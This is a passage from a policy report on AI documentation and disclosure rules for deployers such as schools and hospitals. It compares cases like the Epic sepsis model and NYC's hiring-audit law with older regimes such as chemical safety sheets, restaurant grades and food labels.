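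The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that SAS kept its code and method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual wrong score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

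The court found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and let their claim about unfair procedure go ahead, though it did not find that any particular score was wrong. It rejected their other claims, including the argument that the method was irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district later agreed in a settlement not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to the teachers' union's announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*.

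More documentation of the usual kind would have helped these teachers very little. They already had a general account of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them. The judge compared them with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers knew generally how the laboratory worked, but they could not have their own samples retested because the samples no longer existed. A teacher who suspects an error likewise needs the data behind her own score. Colorado's review process only partly meets this need, since the reviewer must be able to understand the main factors behind a result but not necessarily to recalculate it.

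### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's model warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 in the information it provided. This common measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis despite raising alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient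 with sepsis.

Here the hospital had an accuracy figure, which would have reassured a careful reader. Documentation could have revealed the problem only if Epic had tested the model on patients like Michigan's. Epic released a revised version in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed the definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan results therefore describe an older model, and hospitals need new tests to know how well the current one works for them.

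Michigan could run its test because it had researchers, electronic records and more than 2,500 cases of sepsis, with outcomes known within days. A school of 600 pupils where 5 per cent drop out each year has only 30 such cases a year. If its drop-out tool finds 65 per cent of leavers on average, the share it finds in one year could, by chance, be anywhere from about 48 to 82 per cent. That range includes the 80 per cent the developer reported, so one year's results could not show that the developer's figure was wrong for this school.

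### When the staff or the supplier failed

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, software that searches school camera images for guns, flagged a student holding a bag of chips outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Staff who review alerts for the school system recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Eleven minutes later, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived and drew their guns on the student.

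Maryland's inspector general for education found out why the principal had at first missed the alert's cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove this.

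The district already knew that the software raised false alarms, so it had people check the alerts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. A principal who knew that figure might have waited for the safety office, but the figure came from the district's own use of the software. A description of the model would not have fixed the problem with the text messages. The developer's instructions could have explained how to pass on a cancellation, since oversight measures can include that, but someone would still have had to train the staff.

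A court may now decide how much of the blame belongs to the developer. Four students sued Omnilert, the county and the school board on 17 November 2026. They allege in their complaint that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for*). The students want a court order that bars the county and its schools from using the software until they have proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them.

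The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024 to advise pupils and parents. Within months AllHere, the small company that had built it, collapsed and put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district took the chatbot offline. A former AllHere engineer told the education news site The 74 that the system had shared pupils' personal information with other companies unnecessarily, against the district's rules. Honest documentation of where the data went might have exposed that problem. But model documentation doesn't cover a supplier's finances, and US prosecutors later accused AllHere's founder of deceiving even her investors about the company's finances.

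### Which faults a document could have revealed

The last column of the table assumes that the developer writes truthfully and that someone at the deployer reads the result.

| Case | What the deployer had been told | Who found the fault | Would a document have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv scanners | Advertising promised to detect all weapons; accounts of private warnings differ | Testers, then security researchers and journalists; in Utica, a stabbing | Yes |
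| Wisconsin dropout warnings | A colour for each student, with little training | The state agency, then a reporter and university researchers | Yes, if it gave false alarms by group |
| Houston teacher ratings | A general description; the code was secret | Teachers and their union, through a lawsuit | No, teachers needed the data behind their own scores |
| Epic sepsis model | An accuracy figure from other patients | Researchers using one hospital's records | Only if Epic had tested similar patients |
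| Baltimore County gun alert | Staff knew that alerts needed checking | The district's safety staff; a state inspector found out why police still came | No, the response failed |
| Los Angeles chatbot | Nothing public suggests a warning | The supplier's collapse and a former engineer | Not the finances; possibly the data sharing |

Deployers discovered some faults themselves when they could see at once whether the system was right. Spartanburg could test its scanner with a pistol, and the safety staff in Baltimore County could look at the image. A school can't check a drop-out prediction or an applicant's rank this way. Schools therefore depend most on the developer's figures for these tools, which are also the ones the EU and Colorado rules are most likely to cover.

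In the two cases where a document would clearly have helped, the unfavourable results already existed, so Colorado's duty to disclose *known* limitations would have been enough to reveal them if it had applied. That duty would not have helped with the sepsis model unless Epic already knew that the model performed worse in some hospitals.

### Why successful readings stay out of the news

Any collection of scandals will understate what documentation achieves. These cases became public because someone was hurt, sued or investigated, but schools and hospitals have little reason to announce that they turned a product down. Suppose 200 schools consider a faulty scanner, and 40 turn it down after reading an honest description of the fault. The other 160 buy it, eight of them have a serious incident, and journalists report four. The public record then contains four failures and no successes, even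 though the document kept the scanner out of a fifth of the schools.

Many failures will also go unnoticed. When a tool for predicting drop-outs overlooks a pupil who then leaves, the school has no reason to suspect the software, because the pupil looks like any other leaver. Wisconsin's system had been in use for about ten years before The Markup investigated it. The known cases also over-represent dramatic events and people backed by an organisation, such as Houston's teachers. If a ranking tool wrongly puts an applicant near the bottom, the applicant has no union and may not know that the tool exists. The six cases can therefore show how faults come to light, but not how often documentation prevents harm.

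There seems to be no published case of a school rejecting an AI system because its documentation disclosed a weakness. The closest examples are still the city that restricted its drones and another that turned down a secretive supplier. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off an AI weapons detector in 2026, but TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday* (2026) attributes this to repeated false alarms at the school.

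Some schools have bought scanners with their limits in mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that Philadelphia's superintendent acknowledged that his district's OpenGate scanners are not designed to detect knives. All the city's high schools have ordinary metal detectors. Nearby Upper Darby began using Evolv's scanners in December 2024, shortly after the FTC announced its action. Its superintendent told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "we're looking for guns", and was pleased when the system also caught a student with a knife. Neither report explains how the officials learned about the limits. They could have learned from a document, a salesperson or the news coverage of Utica.

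Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026 and expanded in education, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Some of the new buyers may have read about the knives and decided that a gun detector was still worth having, which would be a good use of disclosure, but others may never have looked. Researchers could find out by requesting purchasing files from public school districts, including those that considered the scanners but didn't buy them. Reporters obtained Charlotte's emails in the same way.

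## What older disclosure rules achieved: chemical safety sheets, restaurant grades and food labels

Some disclosure rules are old enough, and cover enough companies, for researchers to look for effects across a whole industry instead of relying on individual success stories. The closest parallel to AI documentation is the *safety data sheet*, a technical document that suppliers must give to businesses that buy hazardous chemicals. A car repair shop buying paint is much like a school buying a drop-out prediction tool. Both know far less about the product's dangers than the supplier does, and their staff may not have time to study them. Safety data sheets have a poor record. Food labels have a better one, partly because they changed what companies sell. Restaurant hygiene grades, which even sceptics of disclosure counted as a success, look less effective now than they did twenty years ago.

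### Safety data sheets and the firms that receive them

A safety data sheet lists a product's hazardous ingredients and explains how to handle and store it, what protective equipment to wear and what to do after a spill. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol et al., 2008) reviewed 24 studies. Most of the evidence on accuracy showed that sheets left out some of the chemicals present, including known carcinogens and serious *sensitisers* (substances that can make a person allergic to them). Workers struggled with sheets that had complicated language and a poor layout. Studies that looked at awareness and use found that both were too low.

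Many of those sheets predate an international system that standardises their format. *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace*, a report by the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, discussed adopting the system partly because it would make the sheets easier to understand, and the United States later adopted it. Standard headings make a missing section easier to spot, but readers can't tell from them whether the list of ingredients is complete.

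European inspectors still find many faulty sheets. From May 2011 to March 2012, inspectors enforcing REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, visited 1,181 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, in 29 countries, according to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)'s *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*. In early results, 52 per cent of companies had non-compliant sheets (ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance*). In a more recent project, inspectors in 28 countries checked over 2,500 sheets, focusing on requirements introduced in 2023, and found that 35 per cent were non-compliant (Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a trade site's copy of the agency's statement).

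The two percentages don't measure the improvement in compliance that the agency reports, because the first counts companies and the second counts sheets, and a company with ten sheets can fail because of one. Inspectors also choose companies and substances that suit each project, so the results may not represent the whole market. ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) gives the same warning about another inspection project. Still, a failure rate of about a third is high for a document that inspectors check and that European suppliers have had to provide for three decades. Inspectors are also fairly lenient. ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers* reports that they took 665 measures in that other project, of which 69 per cent were verbal or written advice and 4 per cent were fines.

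Stricter rules under REACH gave safety sheets more reliable data but also made them much longer, according to the German article *Risk communication for protection against hazardous substances in the workplace*. The article recommends that suppliers cut the sheets down to the essentials so that people who assess risks at work can use them. Similarly, safety professionals find German technical rules useful, but very small firms often find them too long and too hard to understand.

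Advice can also get lost in the supply chain. Under REACH, manufacturers write exposure scenarios for some substances, which describe the conditions for using them safely. But most businesses buy mixtures, such as paints and cleaning fluids, and the law doesn't require an exposure scenario for a mixture. *The role of European chemical manufacturing companies in promoting effective communication*, an account from within the industry, concludes that the manufacturer's advice often never reaches the person using the product. A school may lose information in the same way when an education company builds a tool on a laboratory's language model.

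When a scenario does arrive, the recipient may find it too long and too generic, because manufacturers try to cover as many workplaces as possible with the same text. The same account notes that the businesses at the end of the chain have been largely absent from discussions about improving the system, which may help to explain why so much of the advice doesn't suit them.

Labour inspectors and safety specialists surveyed for *Occupational exposure limits and REACH requirements in workplace risk management* thought that chemical rules probably have more effect on larger companies, which know more about changes in the law and can afford to measure exposure. The article recommends better safety sheets and better communication between suppliers and users, especially for smaller firms. Mandatory training spreads information even at firms where nobody reads the sheets, and the article points to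 an EU restriction that requires training before people use diisocyanates, a group of chemicals found in paints and foams.

Symbols are quicker to read than a page of text, but workers may need training to understand even these very simple warnings. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study that tested workers on 12 warning symbols. Only three were understood by more than half of the workers: the skull and crossbones (81 per cent), the flame (61 per cent) and the explosion (54 per cent). In another South African study, 52 per cent of 115 farm workers didn't know that pesticide labels carried warning pictograms.

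### COSHH Essentials: turning a hazard code into an instruction

Britain tried a different solution. Instead of asking small firms to interpret a sheet, it gave them a procedure that turns a few facts into an instruction. HSE's *COSHH essentials* (1999) is a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and takes its name from the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations. An employer follows these steps:

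1. Copy the hazard codes from the safety data sheet and look up the substance's hazard group. The groups run from A, the least harmful, to E, with a separate group for harm through the skin.
2. Choose the amount used: grams or millilitres, kilograms or litres, or tonnes or cubic metres.
3. Judge how easily the substance gets into the air. For a solid this depends on how dusty it is, and for a liquid on its boiling point and the temperature at which people work with it.
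4. Find the combination in a table, which gives one of four control approaches: general ventilation, extraction or a similar engineering control, containment, or expert advice.
5. Follow the guidance sheet for that approach and the particular task, such as filling bags, and review the results later.

Suppose a small factory uses a powder with the code H332, which means it is harmful if inhaled. That code puts the powder in group B. The table shows what the guide then recommends.

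| Amount used | As pellets | As a fine powder |
|---|---|---|
| Grams | General ventilation | General ventilation |
| Kilograms | General ventilation | Extraction |
| Tonnes | General ventilation | Containment |

The same hazard code leads to three different instructions, depending on facts that the factory knows better than the supplier. The people who designed the table have already worked out what a general warning means for a workshop like the owner's, so she doesn't have to understand toxicology. A deputy head with a document about the drop-out tool would have to work out alone what it means for the school.

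Workplace air measurements suggest that the instructions are usually adequate but leave some workers exposed. When workers in dyestuff and grinding-wheel production handled powders with extraction running, between 5 and 22 per cent of air samples exceeded the scheme's target range. A simple table can't account for an awkward room or a badly maintained extractor. The measurements test the quality of the advice, which firms still have to follow.

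The scheme also depends on the sheet listing the right codes. The code for a substance that can cause asthma, H334, puts the substance in group E, and the guide's instruction for that group is to get expert advice, however small the amount. If the supplier leaves out that code and lists only skin irritation, the substance falls into group A. A firm that uses a few grams will then conclude that ordinary ventilation is enough to protect its workers from inhaling it. This is a realistic mistake, because Nicol and colleagues found serious sensitisers among the ingredients missing from sheets. The factory owner would probably trust the result more than a vague sheet, because she had followed an official procedure.

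Germany has a similar scheme for small firms, the *Einfaches Maßnahmenkonzept Gefahrstoffe* (simple control scheme for hazardous substances). The German article on risk communication describes it as an established alternative to the technical rules.

### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began requiring hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows in 1998. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, so the main change was that diners could see the result. A score of 90 or more earned an A. The cards cost little compared with the inspections. The county inspected each restaurant two or three times a year without notice, making about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group.

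The most influential study of restaurant grade cards is *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by the economists Jin and Leslie (2003). They found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene when choosing where to eat, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. The improvement in health was too large to come only from diners moving from dirty restaurants to clean ones, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, which would also protect people who never looked at a card.

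The health finding has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital records and separate data on reported illnesses. Jin and Leslie had estimated a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. But a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grade cards appeared, and illness would have fallen as it faded, with or without grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found the same apparent effect in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

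The remaining evidence suggests that restaurants responded to the grade cards. The share with an A rose from 58 per cent when the programme began to 83 per cent in 2003. Some of this increase probably came from cleaner kitchens. But an inspector who knows that one more deduction would drop a restaurant below an A may overlook a cracked tile, so grades can rise without kitchens getting any cleaner.

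*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) had already questioned how well restaurant grading worked in practice, using more than 700,000 inspections from ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York City, a restaurant's score at one inspection poorly predicted its score at the next. Grading could also leave inspectors less time for the most dangerous restaurants, because they had to deal with owners who disputed their grades.

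Diners may read more into a letter grade than they should. New York City introduced its grade cards in July 2010, and Kang found in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* that restaurants with an A had higher customer ratings for food, service and even decor. These ratings were more strongly linked to the A than to the inspection score. This suggests that people give the letter a great deal of weight, although well-run restaurants may also tend to be both clean and attractive.

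### What food labels changed

The evidence for food labels is stronger. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies that introduced labels or menu information, covering 111 interventions in 11 countries (Medical Xpress' *Front and center* (2018)). Their meta-analysis covered what people ate and what companies put in their products.

| What the studies measured | Average change with labelling |
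|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% |

Food labels changed people's diets modestly and only in some respects. The World Obesity Federation's *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* reports that labels made no significant difference to how much sodium, saturated fat, carbohydrate, protein, fruit or whole grain people consumed.

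Sodium shows why producers' response matters. People did not choose measurably less of it because of labels, but companies put less of it in their food. A shopper who buys the same soup every week without reading the label therefore eats less salt. The companies' response may be an example of the telltale heart effect that Loewenstein and colleagues described.

The figures for producers rest on only a few studies, though, and the fall in trans fat probably had several causes. Newspapers and doctors were warning people about trans fat around the time companies had to start listing it, and some governments restricted it. Companies could also replace it with other fats without most customers noticing. Salt is harder to remove because people can taste the difference, which may be why sodium fell so much less. A label seems most likely to change a product when the producer can fix it cheaply.

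### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has applied disclosure rules to AI itself. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has covered employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. An independent auditor must test each year whether the tool's results differ by sex or race. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. These duties fall on the deployer, although most employers lease the software and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to its workings.

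The main result is the *impact ratio*. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

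Few employers have published an audit report. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues kept looking until November 2024 and found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated assessment.

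The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said that it didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that it is exempt or doesn't use such a tool.

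The published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private, because the fine for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

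Even a good ratio can be misleading, because many applicants do not give their sex or race. Suppose an audit finds that a tool advanced 150 of 300 men and 135 of 300 women, a ratio of 0.9. Suppose the tool also advanced 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women who left the question blank. With everyone included, the men's rate is 52.5 per cent, the women's is 38.75 per cent and the ratio is 0.74. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools that appeared to meet the 0.8 standard could often fall below it.

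The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

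The department's head at the time explained to the city council, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. She also said that it had received few complaints. That is poor evidence that employers were complying, because complaints were hard to file and rejected applicants could know little about the tool.

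The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more help from the city's technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in 2026 with more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and, in its 2026 client warning *Don't Try This in New York City*, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The low publication rates come from the law's first 16 months, so they may not predict what employers will do under tougher enforcement.

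### Why the rules had such different effects

Restaurant grades and impact ratios are both easy to compare at a glance, yet nearly every Los Angeles restaurant displayed its grade, while few New York employers published a ratio. The main difference is who controls the information. A county inspector arrives unannounced and decides the grade, and restaurants can't exempt themselves. A New York employer chooses and pays the auditor, decides whether the law applies to it, and can keep a bad result off its website with little risk.

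Fear of comparison therefore gives companies a reason to say nothing if they can avoid publishing, and to improve the product if they can't. Food companies had to print their figures on every packet, where journalists and competitors could read them as easily as shoppers.

Safety data sheets have the opposite weakness. Inspectors check them, but a paint shop can't easily compare two suppliers from two long technical documents, and a supplier has little reason to expect a safer product to win customers. COSHH Essentials makes the information much easier to use, which may help a firm that follows it protect its workers. But it doesn't make suppliers compete on that information, so it gives them no particular reason to replace a dangerous ingredient.

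These explanations come from comparing a handful of rules that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested them by adding inspections or grades to one rule at a time. Restaurant grades are also simple and backed by inspections, yet their benefit remains unproven. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), Leslie himself warned against applying the lesson everywhere. Health insurers, for example, might change their behaviour to earn a better grade even if the criteria were poor. Some of their customers also care most about price, while others care most about quality. Diners all want to avoid food poisoning, but one school might prefer a drop-out tool that misses few leavers and another a tool that raises few false alarms, so they couldn't both rely on a single letter grade to choose one.

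## Proposals for better disclosure and for checks that do not depend on the deployer's reading

If every deputy head received, opened and perfectly understood the developer's document, and the other odds from the earlier calculation stayed the same, a school's chance of catching a fault would rise from 2.4 per cent to 25 per cent. It would go no higher because the developer describes only half of the faults and the school has the power to act only half of the time. Raising it further would require finding the faults that developers leave out, or giving schools more power over the products they use.

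### Short standard labels

A school choosing between two drop-out tools could compare them more easily if each came with a one-page table in the same format. Researchers have tested a similar idea for medicines, the *drug facts box*, which shows side by side the outcomes for people who did and did not take a drug. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic that some patients take alongside an antidepressant. The company's advertisement contained no figure for how well the drug worked. The box shows that an extra 11 per cent of patients improved substantially and an extra 21 per cent developed severe restlessness.

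Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two national randomised trials of the box in 2009. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which clearly worked better. Of those who also received the boxes, 68 per cent chose the better drug, compared with 31 per cent of those who received the standard small print. In the other trial, on heart drugs, 72 per cent of people with a box correctly identified how far a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9 per cent without one, as Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

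A label for the drop-out tool could give staff the figures they would otherwise have to work out from percentages. This label uses the earlier example, in which the tool flags 80 per cent of leavers and 10 per cent of pupils who stay.

| In a school of 600 pupils | If 5% leave | If 20% leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils the tool flags | 81 | 144 |
| Flagged pupils who would have stayed | 57 | 48 |
| Leavers the tool misses | 6 | 24 |

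A head teacher could pick the column closest to her own school without calculating anything. Another row could give the results for pupils who joined mid-year. The label would mainly help her understand the document and relate it to her school.

The 2009 trials probably overstate what layout alone can do, because the people without boxes also had less information. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK residents the same medical facts in either a table or prose. The table improved understanding at every level of education. The overall gain was 0.39 standard deviations, so the average person with a table did better than roughly 65 per cent of people with prose. Six weeks later, when people answered from memory, the advantage had shrunk to 0.12 standard deviations. The table did not change which treatments people recommended, but the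 researchers had chosen treatments with no clear right answer.

A label is also useful only if its numbers are reliable and complete. Schwartz and Woloshin took the numbers for their labels from the FDA's reviews, because drug companies write the official labels and can leave out important results. The official label for the cancer drug Zometa warned that an unapproved higher dose damaged the kidneys, but did not mention that 33 per cent of trial patients on that dose died, compared with 19 per cent on the approved one. No regulator holds similar reviews of drop-out tools, so the developer would have to fill in the table itself. A clear layout could then make a figure from a poor test look more reliable than it is.

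### Why simpler privacy notices changed so little

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, found that simpler notices had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to reveal. They asked people about risky sexual behaviour in an online survey after showing them one of six versions of a privacy notice or a blank screen. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the notice said that the survey's organisers would sell the answers and give them to insurers. People who had seen the notice were pleased with this policy, and so were those who had seen the blank screen. Ben-Shahar (2017) told Congress in *The Failure of Transparency* that a warning box modelled on food labels didn't help either.

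Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosure fails, so he and Chilton circulated their paper before collecting the data. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as wishful thinking.

The two sets of experiments gave people different tasks. The heartburn trial asked them to choose between two drugs and gave them the facts that settled the choice. The survey offered no alternative to compare, and the notice merely delayed the questions people had come to answer. Readers may also disagree about what counts as bad news. Bambauer (2017) argues in *Are Privacy Policies Informational or Ideological?* that everyone wants to avoid the dangers in a safety warning, whereas people do not consistently see a company's data practices as good or bad. This disagreement could explain why people kept sharing their data, but not why simpler notices failed to improve their understanding.

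A more recent experiment suggests that simplification helps if readers know what to look for. Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, had 300 people each accept or reject 36 privacy policies. They listed five practices to watch for in each policy, made people scroll to the end and, in most rounds, rewarded good decisions with a better chance of winning $8. People decided better when the policy was short and left out irrelevant details, even in the rounds with no money at stake.

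Ten irrelevant items did more damage than wordy language. The irrelevant items led people to reject good policies, while wordy language led them to accept bad ones. A developer may therefore lose some sales by padding its document with architecture and computing details, but may gain some by hiding a weakness in long sentences.

A deputy head who uses a list of questions to compare two tools is much like the participants in Bucher's experiment. A teacher who opens a free account is more like the respondents in Ben-Shahar's survey, and a better label would probably not help her much.

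### The "AI Model Facts" proposal

The venture capital firm a16z has proposed a much thinner label. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, suggests a fact sheet with these items:

- the date at which the model's training data end
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- where suitable tests exist, results on standard benchmarks

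Only companies that build base models, the general models on which others build products, would have to publish it. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would be exempt. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in limiting their duties.

The list of languages would be useful to a school with many recent immigrants. The rest of the sheet would hardly help anyone supervise the drop-out tool, because it would describe the laboratory's model, not the product built on it. Perault accepts that lawmakers could ask companies further down the chain for facts they know, such as benchmark results for their own models, but he opposes requiring statements about possible bias or future safety risks.

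Perault's case against longer documents still deserves attention, because a company with six employees can't spread the cost of lawyers and testing over as many customers as a large company can. The US Constitution also limits what a government can make companies say. Perault points to two California disclosure laws that a federal appeals court blocked at least in part, and argues that compulsory commercial disclosures are safest when they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome. A measured error rate seems to fit that description better than a written discussion of what might go wrong, so anyone drafting an American law for schools has a legal as well as a practical reason to ask for test results by group.

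### Different versions for different readers

The head teacher who buys the drop-out tool, the tutor who uses it and the district's data analyst need different things from its documentation. A *layered* document could give the head one page, the tutor a short note on the screen where the flags appear, and the analyst the full test results. Schwartz and Woloshin had a similar plan for their drug facts box, with one version for patients and a more detailed one for doctors.

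Winecoff and Bogen think tailored versions are easier to act on because each can match what its reader has the authority to do. They also warn that simple wording may not be enough. In one study they cite, many non-technical readers could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. A participant in another study expected to lose patience after searching for 30 to 40 seconds. But separate versions take more work to maintain and can come to contradict each other. If an update changes the analyst's version but not the tutor's note, the tutor may follow outdated advice.

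They advise starting with a short document, trying it out on the people who will use it, and then adding or removing material to suit their needs. Most of this advice concerns documents that companies use internally, but it suits schools as well. Lawmakers could require it. Bucher and colleagues describe a British rule that requires financial firms to test communications before sending them to ordinary customers, to check that people can understand them and make good decisions.

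A developer could do this quite cheaply for a school product by showing the document to 20 deputy heads and asking when they should not rely on the tool, with a pass mark of 16 correct answers. If only half of all deputy heads could answer correctly, the document would pass less than once in 100 attempts. Article 13 does not require such a test, and passing one would not make anyone open the document afterwards.

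### Restrictions that the software applies itself

COSHH Essentials turns a chemical's hazard code into an instruction, and AI documents could do something similar. A school can follow "do not use for pupils under 14" because it knows its pupils' ages, but "performance may vary with age" doesn't specify which ages are affected. For the drop-out tool, the instruction might be "If a pupil joined after September, do not treat the absence of a flag as reassuring, and ask the previous school about attendance."

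Some evidence from medicine supports adding this kind of guidance. In a trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin tested short explanations of how to interpret facts about drugs. With an explanation, 71 per cent chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59 per cent without it. When an older drug worked as well as a new one, 53 per cent chose the older drug with an explanation, compared with 34 per cent without. Even with an explanation, many people still chose the other drug.

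If clearer instructions raised the chance that a reader understands and applies a warning from 40 to 80 per cent, the school's overall chance of catching a fault would double to 4.8 per cent. Building restrictions into the product could achieve far more. The drop-out tool could refuse to score pupils under 14, or show "not enough data" for those who joined mid-year. If developers built in such restrictions for every fault they now describe, schools would avoid half of all faults in the example without reading anything.

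Some weaknesses do not fit a simple rule. Winecoff and Bogen note that fixed categories can trigger a review or safeguard automatically, but can also oversimplify a risk and draw attention away from others. A developer might also forbid every use it has not tested, because that costs less than testing. Schools with unusual pupils would then have no tool or, if the restriction was written down but not enforced, would be likely to break it.

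### Letting AI read the documents

A school could give an AI system the developer's document and a few facts about its pupils, and ask which of the limits in the document apply to them. This would be easier if documents were machine-readable, with each item in a fixed field. Even ordinary software could then list every product whose document lacks results by group.

If software opened every document that arrived and correctly linked 80 per cent of the faults described there to the school, the overall chance of catching a fault would rise from 2.4 to 16 per cent. Li and colleagues' audit of medical devices showed that language models can already process large numbers of documents of this kind. But checking whether a summary mentions several test sites is easier than judging whether a weakness matters at a particular school.

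The search behind RiskRAG, the software that drafts risk reports, performed less well. Most of what one version retrieved matched no risk that developers had listed, although their lists were incomplete. Neither study measured how well AI advises a school about its own pupils.

An AI system with a modest error rate could still save a lot of work. Suppose a district has the 74 high-risk documents from the earlier estimate, and seven of them contain results by group. A system that finds 95 per cent of such results, and wrongly reports them in 5 per cent of the other documents, would return about ten documents, three of them by mistake. If it quoted the relevant passages, a technician could check all ten quickly, but would find it harder to notice a passage the system had missed. A fluent summary without quotations would be riskier, since lay people in the skin cancer experiment followed a language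 model's reasons even when its answer was wrong.

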